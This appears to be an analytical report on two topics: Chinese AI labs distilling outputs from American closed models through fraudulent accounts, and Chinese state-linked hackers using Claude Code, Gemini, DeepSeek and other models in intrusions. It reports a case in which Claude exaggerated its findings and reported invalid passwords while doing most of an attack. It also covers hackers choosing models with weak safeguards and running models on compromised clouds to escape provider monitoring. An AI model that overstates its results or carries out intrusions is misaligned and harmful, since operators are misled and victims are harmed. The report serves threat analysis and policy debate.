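OpenAI lets labs that download gpt-oss run it and train other models on its outputs. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using the outputs of their closed models to build competing models, and neither company serves mainland China. The ban on competing models is years old. Lambert writes that academics used to worry about it, but that providers took no action against small developers.

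American officials call the practice theft of intellectual property, but it is less clear that the law does. American copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers probably have no copyright, and a provider would have to rely on its contract or on claims about fraudulent accounts. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

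Downloading a model costs almost nothing and provides everything the model learned in pretraining. Distillation requires an already capable student model and mostly improves the skills that the questions cover. The teacher model's answers are fairly cheap, however. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its small R1 models. At 5,000 tokens each, that many examples would come to 4 billion tokens. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5 as $50 per million output tokens, so buying them from Anthropic would cost about $200,000.

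The two practices also leave different evidence. Meta cannot see who runs Llama, but outsiders can recognise its weights in a published model. Outsiders cannot detect distillation by comparing weights, because the student model's weights do not resemble the teacher's, but the provider can log every request.

Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's answers. This is some evidence of such training, but a model can also learn these phrases from chatbot text on the web. In material published with the *Nature* version of the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that they had not deliberately added such data. The public therefore depends heavily on what American providers disclose about their logs for evidence.

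### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in a memo on 12 February 2026 that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had circumvented its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

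Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used more than 25,000 such accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

| Lab | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange |
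|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

The last column uses Lambert's guess at the length of an exchange, which he made for Moonshot and MiniMax without access to Anthropic's logs.

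Anthropic says that MiniMax and Moonshot mainly wanted Claude's ability to program and use software tools. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning and had the model grade answers. DeepSeek also asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid subjects that China censors.

Anthropic attributed each campaign with "high confidence". It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

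Anthropic's findings are good evidence that people at these labs collected Claude's answers on a large scale, although outsiders cannot inspect the logs. They are weaker evidence of what the labs gained, because Anthropic cannot see how the labs used the answers or how much their models improved. Anthropic also competes with these labs, and it presented its findings as an argument for export controls on chips, which it supports.

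DeepSeek got the most attention but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges disclosed in February. Lambert expected its exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and thought a small team had probably run the project without much of the company knowing.

By October Anthropic had attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). ByteDance may have been an exception among the large companies. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted that progress would be slower, according to Stan's *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (2026).

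### The joint advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the US government's most detailed public accusation. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI abroad. The agencies allege that these companies have taken "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

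The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to the scale of the campaigns and the breach of providers' terms. They call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, based on the campaigns' scale and sophistication. This is a weak argument, because the effort a company puts into collecting data doesn't show how much its models depend on that data.

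Token counts don't show how much these outputs affected the Chinese models either, because a well-chosen example in fine-tuning can affect a model's behaviour far more than a web page in pretraining. The highest estimate for Alibaba, 720 billion tokens, is 2% of the 36 trillion on which it trained Qwen3.

The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much less serious charge than directing them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies present this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated anything.

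The agencies call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data. DeepSeek had said the figure covered only V3's official training run and excluded earlier research and work on data. The criticism therefore applies more to commentators who treated $5.6 million as the whole cost of the model than to DeepSeek. Buying the data would have added little to the total. Even at Fable 5's price, the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would cost less than $200,000. The cost of the data would be far larger if it included a share of what American companies spent developing the teacher models.

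One of the 18 entries on the agencies' list for Moonshot is gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model. Moonshot could have downloaded it, run it on its own machines and trained on its outputs, all with OpenAI's permission. Alibaba openly did this with the larger gpt-oss-120b. The entry doesn't belong in a list of restricted models from which Moonshot supposedly extracted proprietary capabilities. It is also unclear how the agencies learned of Moonshot's use of the model, since OpenAI receives no logs from downloaded copies. A hosting company may have supplied the information.

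Other entries suggest that the agencies compiled the list carelessly. It includes both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes GPT-3, a model from 2020 whose outputs could have done very little to improve Moonshot's models at programming or mathematics.

### Testing the dates

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and at least eight of the 12 models came out later. The table shows the first DeepSeek release that could have used each model, allowing about four weeks to collect its answers and train on them.

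| American model | Released | First DeepSeek release that could have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

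The agencies most likely use "R1" and "V3" for whole series of models, including later updates. They seem to do the same with MiniMax. They write that it used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so they probably mean a later version of M2. This still doesn't fit the period they give for DeepSeek, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, well after mid-2025. Either the period or the list must be wrong.

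Of the models listed, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before the original R1. The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which OpenAI never sold under those names. They are probably GPT-4.1 mini and nano, released in April 2025.

The original R1 caused most of the alarm in Washington. It did so much better than GPT-4o on the AIME mathematics competition that it cannot have learned its mathematics just by imitating GPT-4o's solutions. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, available since September 2024, would be a more plausible source. Lambert recalls that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of obtaining its models' hidden reasoning. The agencies do not include o1 in their list, but they may have evidence that they chose not to publish.

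The accusation about R1 has nevertheless become common in Washington. Mahmood (2026) told a House hearing in April that DeepSeek had created R1 through the "first highly publicized distillation attack". As he noted, DeepSeek had described using external data to improve the model, but that data may not have come from an American model.

### Kimi K3 and the Chinese replies

According to Anthropic's announcement, Claude Fable 5 became available on 9 June 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days later, on 16 July. On 22 July, Kratsios wrote that the government had "information" that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

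Moonshot denied that it had built K3 through distillation and credited its own innovations. Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman initially said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). On 30 September, however, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

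More support for the charge had appeared by then. The joint advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

Lambert still thinks Fable 5 probably had no influence on K3, given the timing. Labs can react quickly, as MiniMax showed when it switched to a new Claude model within a day. Thirty-seven days is enough time to collect a million answers and fine-tune on them, but not to pretrain a model of K3's size. It seems plausible that Moonshot collected Fable's outputs, but unlikely that most of K3's ability came from them.

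The Chinese Ministry of Commerce gave the government's first direct reply on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that American officials had ignored the short time between the Chinese and American releases. CSET, which translated the statement, notes that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that the practice is common in both countries.

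The ministry's claim about American companies is partly true. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines Lab used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors from training on Claude's outputs. Kratsios made a similar distinction when he called legitimate distillation vital and objected to the "covert" kind.

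On 24 July Nvidia published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised data collection. According to Caixin Global, the signatories wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies instead of sweeping restrictions. They also have business reasons to keep open models available; Nvidia, for example, sells chips that run them.

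Alibaba had not commented on Anthropic's June accusation when the state-run Global Times published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian discussed Anthropic's motives and how common distillation is, but not whether Alibaba's staff sent the 28.8 million requests.

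### How much distillation contributes

Nobody appears to have measured how much of a leading Chinese model's performance comes from training on American models' outputs. To do so, a lab would have to train the same base model with and without those outputs and compare the results. In a DeepSeek experiment, Qwen2.5-32B gained far more from training on R1's outputs than from reinforcement learning alone, which shows that distillation can help a weaker model a great deal. But the teacher in that experiment was DeepSeek's own model, and a leading lab's model starts much closer to its teacher in ability.

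In February 2026 Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model but did not consider it a crucial factor in the labs' abilities. Using the data well is a research problem, because training on a good model's answers sometimes makes another model worse, and the strongest model is often not the best source of training data.

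After K3 came out, Lambert argued that distillation was becoming less important as labs relied more on reinforcement learning. He was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation also happens during reinforcement learning and was becoming more important. Lambert said Chinese labs could not afford to use Fable that way. His objection is weaker for cheaper models, and Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude on a small scale to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field where American labs are far ahead, such as research-level physics problems.

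Other estimates are also judgments rather than measurements. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that outputs from leading models are an efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but that Chinese labs would not suffer greatly without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some labs if distillation ended. Independent start-ups would be hit hardest, because large companies have plenty of data from their own products.

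Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the April hearing that the campaigns were serious and should be prevented, but did "not fully explain" China's progress (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*). He pointed to published Chinese research that American scientists recognise as innovative. An article in Just Security gives distillation more weight, arguing that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". The two views are compatible. On the public evidence, distillation was a useful shortcut for several labs, but the agencies have not shown that it was the core of the labs' work.

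### Distillation in military research

Chinese military researchers have also distilled American models, but on a much smaller scale. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (AsiaOne, 2026). Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed more than 60 of the papers, and Reuters found another two dozen cases.

The clearest example is the 2025 paper from PLA Unit 96941, whose researchers wanted a Chinese model that could handle classified information inside military networks. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, which Reuters describes as sensitive military source code, and trained the Chinese model on the summaries. If they sent such code to OpenAI, they took much the same risk they wanted to avoid, so they presumably used only the Chinese model for classified code.

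Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write training examples for a text classifier. The classifier sorts social media posts for monitoring and content moderation. Anthropic told Reuters that it monitors for violations of its policies.

In both cases, researchers distilled a closed American model, but neither model was especially capable. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model. By 2025 the researchers could have used Qwen or DeepSeek on their own computers, without sending anything abroad. Cheung says the papers show researchers trying to transfer "expensive, proprietary reasoning" from Western models. That may be true of other papers in the collection, but code summaries and sample posts are poor examples of such reasoning.

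Some of the papers describe a different practice, using distillation to shrink a model. In 2024, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model this way so that it could run on a drone, even without a communications link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science did the same with a target-recognition model for simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not say who developed the original models and mentions no American model in either project. The total of more than 80 papers and patents should therefore not be treated as a count of military projects that trained on American outputs.

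## Which models Chinese state-linked hackers use, 2024 to 2026

When investigators have publicly named the AI model that a Chinese state-linked group used, it has usually been a closed American model or DeepSeek. They did not name Llama, Mistral, Gemma or gpt-oss in any of the cases below. It is hard to tell whether hackers used those models anyway, because models that hackers run on their own machines leave no provider logs.

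Security firms call a group "China-nexus" or "PRC-nexus" when they connect it to China, but they do not always say whether a government agency was in charge. Google uses names beginning with "UNC" for activity it has not yet matched to an established group.

### Closed American models

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first cases in February 2024, after closing accounts they linked to five state-affiliated groups, two of them Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon had used OpenAI's models to research companies and security tools, debug code and write text that looked suitable for phishing. Salmon Typhoon had used them to translate technical papers, look up public information about intelligence agencies and get help with programming. Microsoft had not found a significant attack that relied on the models, and OpenAI thought they added little to what hackers could already do with other tools.

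In October 2025 OpenAI banned more Chinese-language accounts whose users had used ChatGPT to work on phishing and malware. The users had also asked ChatGPT what else they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not see what they then did with DeepSeek.

Google has published the most cases, almost all of them about its own Gemini models. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), the company's team for tracking hackers, described a suspected Chinese actor that used Gemini at several stages of one campaign, beginning with research on the targets. The May 2026 issue of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reports that APT27, a long-established Chinese group, used Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays that hide where an attack comes from. UNC2814 used Gemini to help look for flaws in routers and similar devices. UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and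 Southeast Asia, pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models.

Google's September report describes heavier use. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, the Chinese group APT24 used Gemini for work including gathering intelligence, developing attack tools and writing propaganda. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), another alleged Chinese group tried to design an automated hacking system with Gemini but never got beyond trying to build it. Google said at the time that it had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. That may have changed by November, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", described a growing move towards autonomous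 systems made up of several agents.

Anthropic disclosed the most ambitious case in November 2025. It judged with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations that September. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made only a few decisions in each intrusion. The hackers succeeded against a few targets. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, calls the approach "error-prone and noisy" and thinks it looked like an experiment in supporting China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic did not publish the technical evidence for its attribution, so outsiders could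 not check it.

In another case, researchers at the security firm CyCraft found hackers' files on a public shared drive. The drive held thousands of Chinese-language screenshots from a start-up of about ten people that develops hacking tools, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg story. During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers asked ChatGPT for help with software to read messages they had copied from an employee's computer. The start-up charged 300,000 to 500,000 yuan ($44,500 to $74,000) for its software, and at least four hacking groups were customers. One customer's activity overlaps with that of Mustang Panda, a group that the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. The overlap is fairly good evidence that this customer had a state link, but weaker evidence that the start-up itself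 worked for the state.

Two further cases involve Claude Code. The Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that a Chinese group called Slime22 had used it to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. TrendAI Research's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026) describes an unknown actor, "possibly Earth Lamia", that used it as an autonomous agent against an organisation in Thailand. Earth Lamia is linked to China, but the report's attribution is tentative.

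Claude Code is a program that passes instructions to a model and carries out the model's replies on the user's computer. The model is normally Claude, but users can connect the program to others, and DeepSeek and Zhipu both publish guides for doing this. Traces of Claude Code on a victim's network therefore don't prove that the hackers used Claude. This uncertainty doesn't apply to Anthropic's own case, because the requests reached its servers.

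| Reported by | Group | Model | Task | Link to the Chinese state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, February 2024 | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon | OpenAI's models | Research, translation, programming | Asserted, no confidence level | No significant attack found |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Unnamed | Claude | Most stages of an intrusion | High confidence | A few of about 30 targets breached |
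| Google, May 2026 | APT27 | Gemini | Software for a relay network | "PRC-nexus" | Not reported |
| Google, May 2026 | UNC2814 | Gemini | Looking for flaws in devices | Associated with China | Not reported |
| Google, September 2026 | APT24 | Gemini | Intelligence, attack tools, propaganda | "PRC-nexus" | Not reported |
| CyCraft, 2026 | Tool vendor | ChatGPT | Reading copied messages | Through one customer | Not reported |
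| TeamT5, August 2026 | Slime22 | Claude | Exploring a company's network | Chinese group, state role not specified | Moved between systems |
| TrendAI, first half of 2026 | Possibly Earth Lamia | Probably Claude | Exploring a network, collecting passwords | Weak | Not reported |

### DeepSeek

TeamT5 provides most of the public evidence that state-linked groups use Chinese open-weight models. In August 2026 it said it had recently obtained scripts and logs showing hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek throughout their operations, along with other open models. It could not always tell which model a group had used.

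| Group | Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimfengxi | DeepSeek | Writing code to exploit software flaws | Code produced |
| Huapi | A Chinese model, probably DeepSeek | Attacking a Taiwanese company's email system | Not reported |
| Teleboyi | DeepSeek | Collecting internet addresses, mapping a company's domains | 1,000 addresses collected |

These tasks are modest compared with those in Anthropic's case. An experienced hacker could do all of them without AI, and a model mainly saves time. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, said hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is "relatively powerful with very low cyber guardrails". He said Western models are in high demand but take much more effort to misuse. According to NDTV, DeepSeek also appeals to hackers because it is cheap to run and can be customised.

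It is unclear whether the groups downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for its online service. The interest in customising suggests that some ran their own copies, but a group that only wants a script could use the online service cheaply. DeepSeek would then have logs of the requests, though it does not appear to publish reports on hackers as American companies do. This matters for debates about open weights because hackers who use the online service would not be affected if DeepSeek stopped publishing its models.

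Accounts differ slightly on whether hackers also use Kimi K3, Moonshot's more powerful model. NDTV reports that researchers had recorded no incidents involving K3 and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026) says such models are too costly to "deploy broadly", which could mean that hackers use K3 occasionally. But CybersecAsia gives no example and based its article on other outlets' reports of TeamT5's research, so "broadly" is probably loose paraphrasing. The lack of cases is weak evidence of hackers' preferences anyway, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, only about six weeks before the CybersecAsia article, and investigators often take months to discover an intrusion.

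Some policy reports claim more than this evidence supports. *Red Lines* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says in its introduction that Chinese AI systems "are powering cyber campaigns against U.S. infrastructure". It cites two sources for this and related claims. One is a press release that two senators issued three weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, apparently in response to it. The hackers in that case had used an American model. The other is a US government evaluation of what DeepSeek's models can do. Neither source documents a campaign against American infrastructure that used a Chinese model.

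### Did AI double the number of attacks?

TeamT5 also said state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and developing malware. The timing suggests a link but does not show that AI caused the increase.

Chinese attacks on Taiwan were already rising quickly before DeepSeek became popular. According to *Cyber menu 2025*, by Estonia's state cybersecurity agency RIA, Taiwan reported in January 2025 that these attacks had doubled. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.4 million attacks a day on government networks in 2024, up from 1.2 million in 2023. DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of 2024 and R1 the following month, so neither could have caused that increase. The bureau later reported a much smaller rise for 2025, the first year in which hackers could have used R1. Its figures count attempts of every kind and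 are not comparable with TeamT5's, but they show that attacks can double without DeepSeek and that not every measure doubled after R1's release.

Other explanations are possible. Groups may have hired more people or received new orders from the government, and contractors sell ready-made tools to several groups. TeamT5 may also have become better at finding attacks, or gained customers whose networks it can observe. The groups that adopted AI early may already have been the most active and fastest-growing. If a model makes it easy to probe hundreds more companies, the number of attacks can double while the number of successful break-ins hardly changes.

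A better test would compare groups that adopted AI with similar groups that did not, over the same months. Suppose that attacks by the first set rose from 100 to 210, and attacks by the second from 100 to 170. The adopters more than doubled their attacks, but most of that growth also happened without AI. The increase associated with AI would be

210 / 170 ≈ 1.24

or about 24%. Even this would only be an estimate, because the two sets of groups could differ in other ways. NDTV's account of TeamT5's findings includes no such comparison, nor does it say what TeamT5 counted as an attack or over what period.

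It is still plausible that AI contributed. TeamT5 has logs of hackers giving routine work to DeepSeek, and the time saved should let the same people attack more targets.

### Claude Code and DeepSeek together

Researchers at Hunt, a company that tracks hackers' servers, found a campaign that used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro together. They followed a known malware control system to a server where the operators had left 2,431 files open to anyone, including logs and instructions for the AI tools. Cyber Security News' *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the working folders for Taiwanese targets dated from 8 to 12 June 2026.

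The operators took employees' national identity records from a Thai government system and citizens' complaints from a system in Afghanistan. They also obtained access keys to cloud services in a campaign against eight Taiwanese companies. They seem to have achieved less against American targets. They mapped some of NASA's websites and left unfinished copies of login pages for the D.C. Council and a county in Pennsylvania.

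Cyber Security News describes Claude Code and DeepSeek as two language models with different jobs. Claude Code ran commands and kept the session going, while DeepSeek did the reasoning and wrote the scripts. The same division would appear if the operators had connected the Claude Code program to DeepSeek's model. In that case, the operators did not use a Claude model, and the campaign should be counted only among the DeepSeek cases. The operators' logs could settle this if they record which model answered each request.

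The link to the Chinese state is also uncertain. The article first calls the campaign state-sponsored, but concludes only that the evidence "strongly supports a China-based threat grouping". It cites notes in simplified Chinese, 13 servers on Hong Kong networks, and targets that match the interests of Chinese intelligence. Most of the targets do, but the group also targeted payment companies in Europe, Australia and Asia, which is more typical of criminals. The group could be a state contractor that also steals money for itself. American prosecutors have accused Chinese hackers of doing both before.

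### Cases where nobody has named the model

Investigators can often tell that hackers used AI but not which model. TrendAI Research found that Earth Krahang, a China-aligned group that targets governments, had improved a publicly available attack program with generative AI. The group had installed Trae, a programming tool from ByteDance, on one of its servers. Trae has offered models from several companies, so its presence does not identify the one the group used. Earth Naga, which TrendAI associates with the better-known group Flax Typhoon, left a model's replies as comments in a malicious script, but TrendAI does not say which model wrote them.

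The security firm Bitdefender has medium confidence that SilkParasite, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia, is connected to China. The group built seven families of malware, five of them previously unknown. According to Uren, Bitdefender found leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys, which are common in AI-written code. Two of the programs also had the same overall design but used different programming languages, as if a model had implemented one specification twice. Bitdefender acknowledges that the similarity is not conclusive. Uren still finds the case more worrying than the one Anthropic disclosed, because SilkParasite seems to use AI for careful engineering that makes its operations harder to detect.

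Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese actor that used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The agents chose which tools to run and checked possible weaknesses with little supervision. Google names the software that coordinated the agents but not the model it used.

### Two cases with no known state link

Some of the best-documented uses of Chinese models are by hackers with no known connection to the Chinese state. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, described a lone operator who used DeepSeek to attack more than 460 systems and broke into at least three organisations. CybersecAsia lists this person among the state-affiliated groups in TeamT5's research, but the case comes from Unit 42.

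The operator had also tried Claude Code and OpenAI's models. According to CybersecAsia, these tools' safety measures blocked the requests, and the operator lost an account. This is only one case, but it supports Li's explanation of why hackers choose DeepSeek.

The other case is a series of breaches at South Korean banks in September and October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that attackers had reached at least seven financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank, and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes and borrowing histories.

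Officials suspected that the hacker who attacked South Korean banks had used ARTEX, a Chinese-developed program that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses. According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, the security firm CrowdStrike found that the hacker had used ARTEX and several models. Lee lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, and mentions separate Claude Code sessions. Coker (2026), in *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, writes that the hacker used Claude, but Lee lists no Claude model. The hacker may have connected Claude Code to one or more of the other models.

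CrowdStrike described a possibly Chinese-speaking actor who wanted money, which is a weaker claim than the word "Chinese" in Coker's headline. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) calls the hacker unidentified. As of 8 October, the police did not know whether the hacker was one person or an organised group. A Chinese speaker could live outside China, and a hacker living in China would not necessarily work for the government.

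Using a Chinese model is not evidence of a hacker's nationality either, because anyone can download one. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team found malware that used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands. The team attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China cited the South Korean breaches in their November report as "an early warning". The committees were warning about powerful Chinese models that anyone can use, so the hacker's identity doesn't affect their argument. But the case would be a misleading example of how the Chinese state uses AI.

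Lone attackers also make attribution harder. Anthropic said in its September 2026 threat report that AI now lets them run state-level hacking campaigns (Riley, 2026, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*). If Anthropic is right, investigators can no longer treat a campaign's scale as a sign that a government was behind it.

### Western open-weight models

None of the attributed cases above involves a named Western open-weight model. The closest documented use of Llama is in the "Peer Review" surveillance tool, which monitored social media rather than breaking into computers. OpenAI did not establish who the tool's operators worked for. The PLA's notices for cyber-training facilities name DeepSeek.

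One case may have involved a Western model. Google suspects that UNC6508, a China-linked espionage group, ran open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. The group has targeted academic, medical and military research institutions in North America since at least 2023, and some of its intrusions went unnoticed for more than a year. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, explains that this gave the hackers free computing power and let them avoid some of the monitoring by commercial AI services. The victims were then largely responsible for noticing the activity. Neither Ticong nor SiliconANGLE names the models, which could have been Llama, gpt-oss, Qwen or something else.

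Investigators can identify a Western open-weight model when they recover the software that calls it. In August 2025 the security firm ESET found a ransomware program that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b through Ollama, less than a month after the model's release. ESET could identify the model because its name was in the code. The program turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

By the autumn of 2026, hackers had little technical reason to prefer a Western open-weight model. The House committees write that, according to an American developer, Zhipu's newest model could build complete attack programs about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far for cyber tasks. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking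 threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security company Graphistry called an earlier version, GLM-5.2, the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work.

In 2023 and early 2024, by contrast, Llama was among the best open-weight models, and Chinese military researchers were adapting it. If state-linked hackers ever used Llama widely, it was probably then. Evidence from this period is the most limited because security firms had only begun to look for language models in hackers' tools.

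### What the missing logs hide

The missing logs skew public reports towards closed models. The size of this distortion depends on how often each kind of use becomes public. If C is the number of operations with closed models, L the number with local models, which hackers run on their own machines, and p and q the shares of each that someone detects and reports, then

reported closed / reported local = (C × p) / (L × q)

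A simple count of published cases almost certainly exaggerates the role of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because operations that use closed models are more likely to become public than those that use local ones. If hackers ran 100 operations with each kind of model, and 30% of the closed-model operations and 5% of the local-model ones became public, the public would learn of 30 and five respectively. People might then conclude that hackers use closed models six times as often. These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

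Recovered scripts, logs and screenshots partly correct the distortion, because they can reveal any model a hacker used. TeamT5, Hunt and CyCraft all learned about AI use this way. But Hunt and CyCraft found their files because the operators had left them on the open internet, so this kind of evidence over-represents careless groups. A careful group leaves much less behind, especially if it uses a model only to write code on its own computers, because the finished program then contains no model name or server address.

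Malware that calls a model while it runs is easier to classify. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported that hackers had begun using such malware in real operations. Most hackers, however, use AI for research and programming, long before any code reaches a victim. In one criminal case from 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had high confidence that a model had helped write an attack program, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini but did not name another.

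The same reasoning limits what can follow from the lack of Llama cases. If each operation with a Western open-weight model has a probability q of becoming public with the model named, the chance that n independent operations produce no such case is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives the largest number of operations for which this chance is still at least 5%.

| Share of operations that become public | Operations that could have gone unreported |
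|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 1% | 298 |

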